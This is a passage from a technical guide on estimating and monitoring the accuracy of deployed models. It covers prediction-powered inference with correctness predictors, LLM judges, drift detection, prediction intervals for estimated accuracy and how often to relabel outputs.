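Suppose the predictor's average score on 10,000 outputs is 0.85. The operator labels a random sample of 200 and finds that the labels average 0.04 lower than the scores. The corrected accuracy is 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81. If the differences between labels and scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021. Sampling error in the average of the 10,000 scores adds almost nothing to this. From the 200 labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.81 × 0.19/200) = 0.028, and matching the corrected estimate's precision without the predictor would take about 340 labels.

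The correction works even if the predictor is badly biased, but the gain in precision depends on how well its scores match the labels, and 0.30 is a good match. The predictor in the earlier ten-film example removed about a fifth of the baseline Brier score. With a predictor of that quality, 200 labels would give only about as much precision as 250 labels used alone.

A poor predictor can increase the standard error. If the scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 but were unrelated to correctness, the standard error would be 0.033, which is larger than it would be using the labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, prevents this by multiplying the scores in both sums by a number *λ* estimated from the data. When *λ* is 1 the formula is unchanged, and when *λ* is 0 it uses only the labels.

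This adjustment matters for language models that act as judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the model agreed with them 68.34% of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons, adding such a judge with *λ* = 1 would raise the standard error by about 13%. The best *λ* would be about 0.37, which would lower the standard error as much as collecting about 16% more labels. The study's remedy was to train a correctness predictor, a classifier that predicts when the judge will agree with people, and use it to filter the judge's verdicts.

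The labeled outputs must be a random sample of those whose accuracy the operator wants to know. If reviewers label only the outputs that the predictor flags, the correction will be wrong for the rest. Operators can label doubtful outputs more often, but they must then give those labels less weight to offset their higher chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, and that newer versions let operators change what they label as results come in.

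The result is an average over all outputs, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. It also doesn't give the accuracy of the outputs that a system selects from many candidates. To estimate that accuracy, the operator has to label a sample of the selected outputs.

### How a predictor goes out of date

Updating the base system can make a predictor unreliable even if the new version is better. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on the answers of a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher overall, so new labels and a new pass mark were enough to fix the problem. This fix isn't available for software tests,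 which only pass or fail a program.

New kinds of input can also spoil the predictor, and they sometimes leave signs that an operator can detect without labels:

| Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The average score falls | Inputs on which the system is wrong but the predictor is confident |
| A classifier can tell new inputs from old ones | Whether the difference affects accuracy |
| The system and a second model disagree more often | Mistakes that both make |

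The classifier in the second row is trained to tell whether an input came from the original test set or from current use. It has found no difference if it does no better than guessing. Near-perfect accuracy means the inputs have changed, but the change may be harmless, such as a new label in the corner of every X-ray.

Engineers can also train a monitor on changes they expect, as Vardal and colleagues did with haze and blur in images of road signs. Their monitor put 92% of test images in the right band of expected accuracy, compared with 60% for always choosing the most common band. But the test images had the same levels of haze and blur as the training images, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle snow or a cracked lens. Vardal and colleagues rebuild the monitor whenever they retrain the sign-reading program.

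Surrogates of simulations need similar checks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a method called PAGER that combines the surrogate's uncertainty from lack of data with a measure of how inconsistent a prediction is with the training data. The second measure is necessary because a surrogate can be wrong where its uncertainty is low. In a large physics simulation, the surrogate can handle most time steps, and the program can fall back on the full physics code whenever PAGER detects a likely failure.

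Some changes can be detected only with new labels. Suppose a new disease produces the same shadows on an X-ray as an old one, and the program keeps diagnosing the old one. The X-rays, the program's answers and the predictor's scores all look the same as before, but more of the answers are wrong.

### An interval for the estimated accuracy

When labels aren't available, the usual standard error is a misleading guide to how far an operator can trust the predictor's estimate of overall accuracy. For 10,000 outputs with an average score of 0.85, the standard error might be 0.0025, which suggests that the true accuracy is between 0.845 and 0.855. In the earlier case, the true accuracy was 0.81. The standard error accounts only for random variation in which outputs arrived, and most of the error in that case came from bias in the scores.

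Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, trained another model to predict the size of that error. It sits above the correctness predictor, which sits above the base system, so they call it a "meta-meta-model". They built it as follows:

1. Take 15 public datasets of tabular data and create hundreds of artificial shifts in each. For example, the training data might contain mostly people under 40 and the later data mostly people over 40.
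2. For each shift, train a base system and a correctness predictor on the earlier data, then use the predictor to estimate accuracy on the later data.
3. Record *δ*, the absolute difference between the estimated and true accuracy.
4. Train a model to predict a margin *u* for the error from signs that need no new labels, such as changes in the distribution of scores.
5. Test it on a dataset that played no part in its training.

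The model in step 4 minimizes a cost that penalizes margins that are too narrow or too wide:

cost = *α* · max(*δ* − *u*, 0) + (1 − *α*) · max(*u* − *δ*, 0).

With *α* = 0.9, the penalty for a margin that is one percentage point too narrow is nine times the penalty for one that is a point too wide. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the margin covers the error 90% of the time.

The most useful signals came from classifiers trained to distinguish the old data from the new. Using only these signals raised the cost by 16% compared with using all the signals, while using only the base system's own confidence and predictions raised it by 30%.

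For the main correctness predictor, the average cost over a range of *α* values was 2.41 with margins based on the standard error and 1.33 with the new method. Much of that improvement didn't require the new model. When Elder and colleagues multiplied the standard error by a constant chosen on the artificial shifts, the cost fell to 1.77, and a single fixed margin for every case brought it to 1.83. An operator could therefore get more than half of the improvement by simulating some shifts and measuring the errors in the estimates.

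The new method also had the lowest cost in tests on a more realistic kind of shift, in which a group of similar cases appears or disappears. But both kinds of shift changed only how often each case occurred, not the right answer for a given case, so the margins don't allow for changes like the new disease. The base systems were also simple models, logistic regressions and random forests.

### How often to relabel

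The right schedule depends on how large a drop in accuracy the operator needs to detect, and how soon. Suppose the operator knows the old accuracy well and uses prediction-powered inference, and the differences between labels and scores still have a standard deviation of 0.30. The operator then needs about (2.8 × 0.30/*d*)² labels for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size *d* at the 5% significance level. That is about 20 labels for a drop of 20 percentage points, 200 for six points and 800 for three points.

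At ten labels a day, the operator would need two days to notice a drop of 20 points, almost three weeks to notice one of six points, and 11 weeks to notice one of three. Labeling a few outputs every day is usually better than labeling a large batch once a quarter, because the operator notices serious failures sooner. Frequent checking causes more false alarms, however. If an operator tests 20 separate batches at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. "Anytime-valid" statistical methods keep this risk within a chosen limit however often the operator looks. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) lists them alongside prediction-powered inference as ways to save labels when estimating a single score.

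New labels are needed straight away after events such as an update to the base system, retraining of the predictor or a clear change in the inputs. To test how such changes affect an audit, Ma and Zhao audited 12 surrogates that predicted how accurately neural networks would classify one set of images, then used the surrogates to choose networks for two other sets. A new audit took 120 true evaluations, the same as the original, and all 24 renewed guarantees held. The surrogates' overall rank correlation with the truth was about 0.6 to 0.7 on all three image sets, so checking it would not have revealed the change of task.

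If a predictor fails an audit, labeling randomly chosen outputs is an inefficient way to repair it. Ma and Zhao damaged a perfect surrogate by adding overestimates, then replaced its predictions with true values until it passed again. When they started with the highest predictions, this took 50 to 530 corrections. When they chose predictions at random, 6,400 corrections weren't enough in any case they tried. An operator with a limited labeling budget therefore needs to label some outputs at random, to measure overall accuracy, and some of the highest-scoring outputs, to find the errors most likely to be selected.
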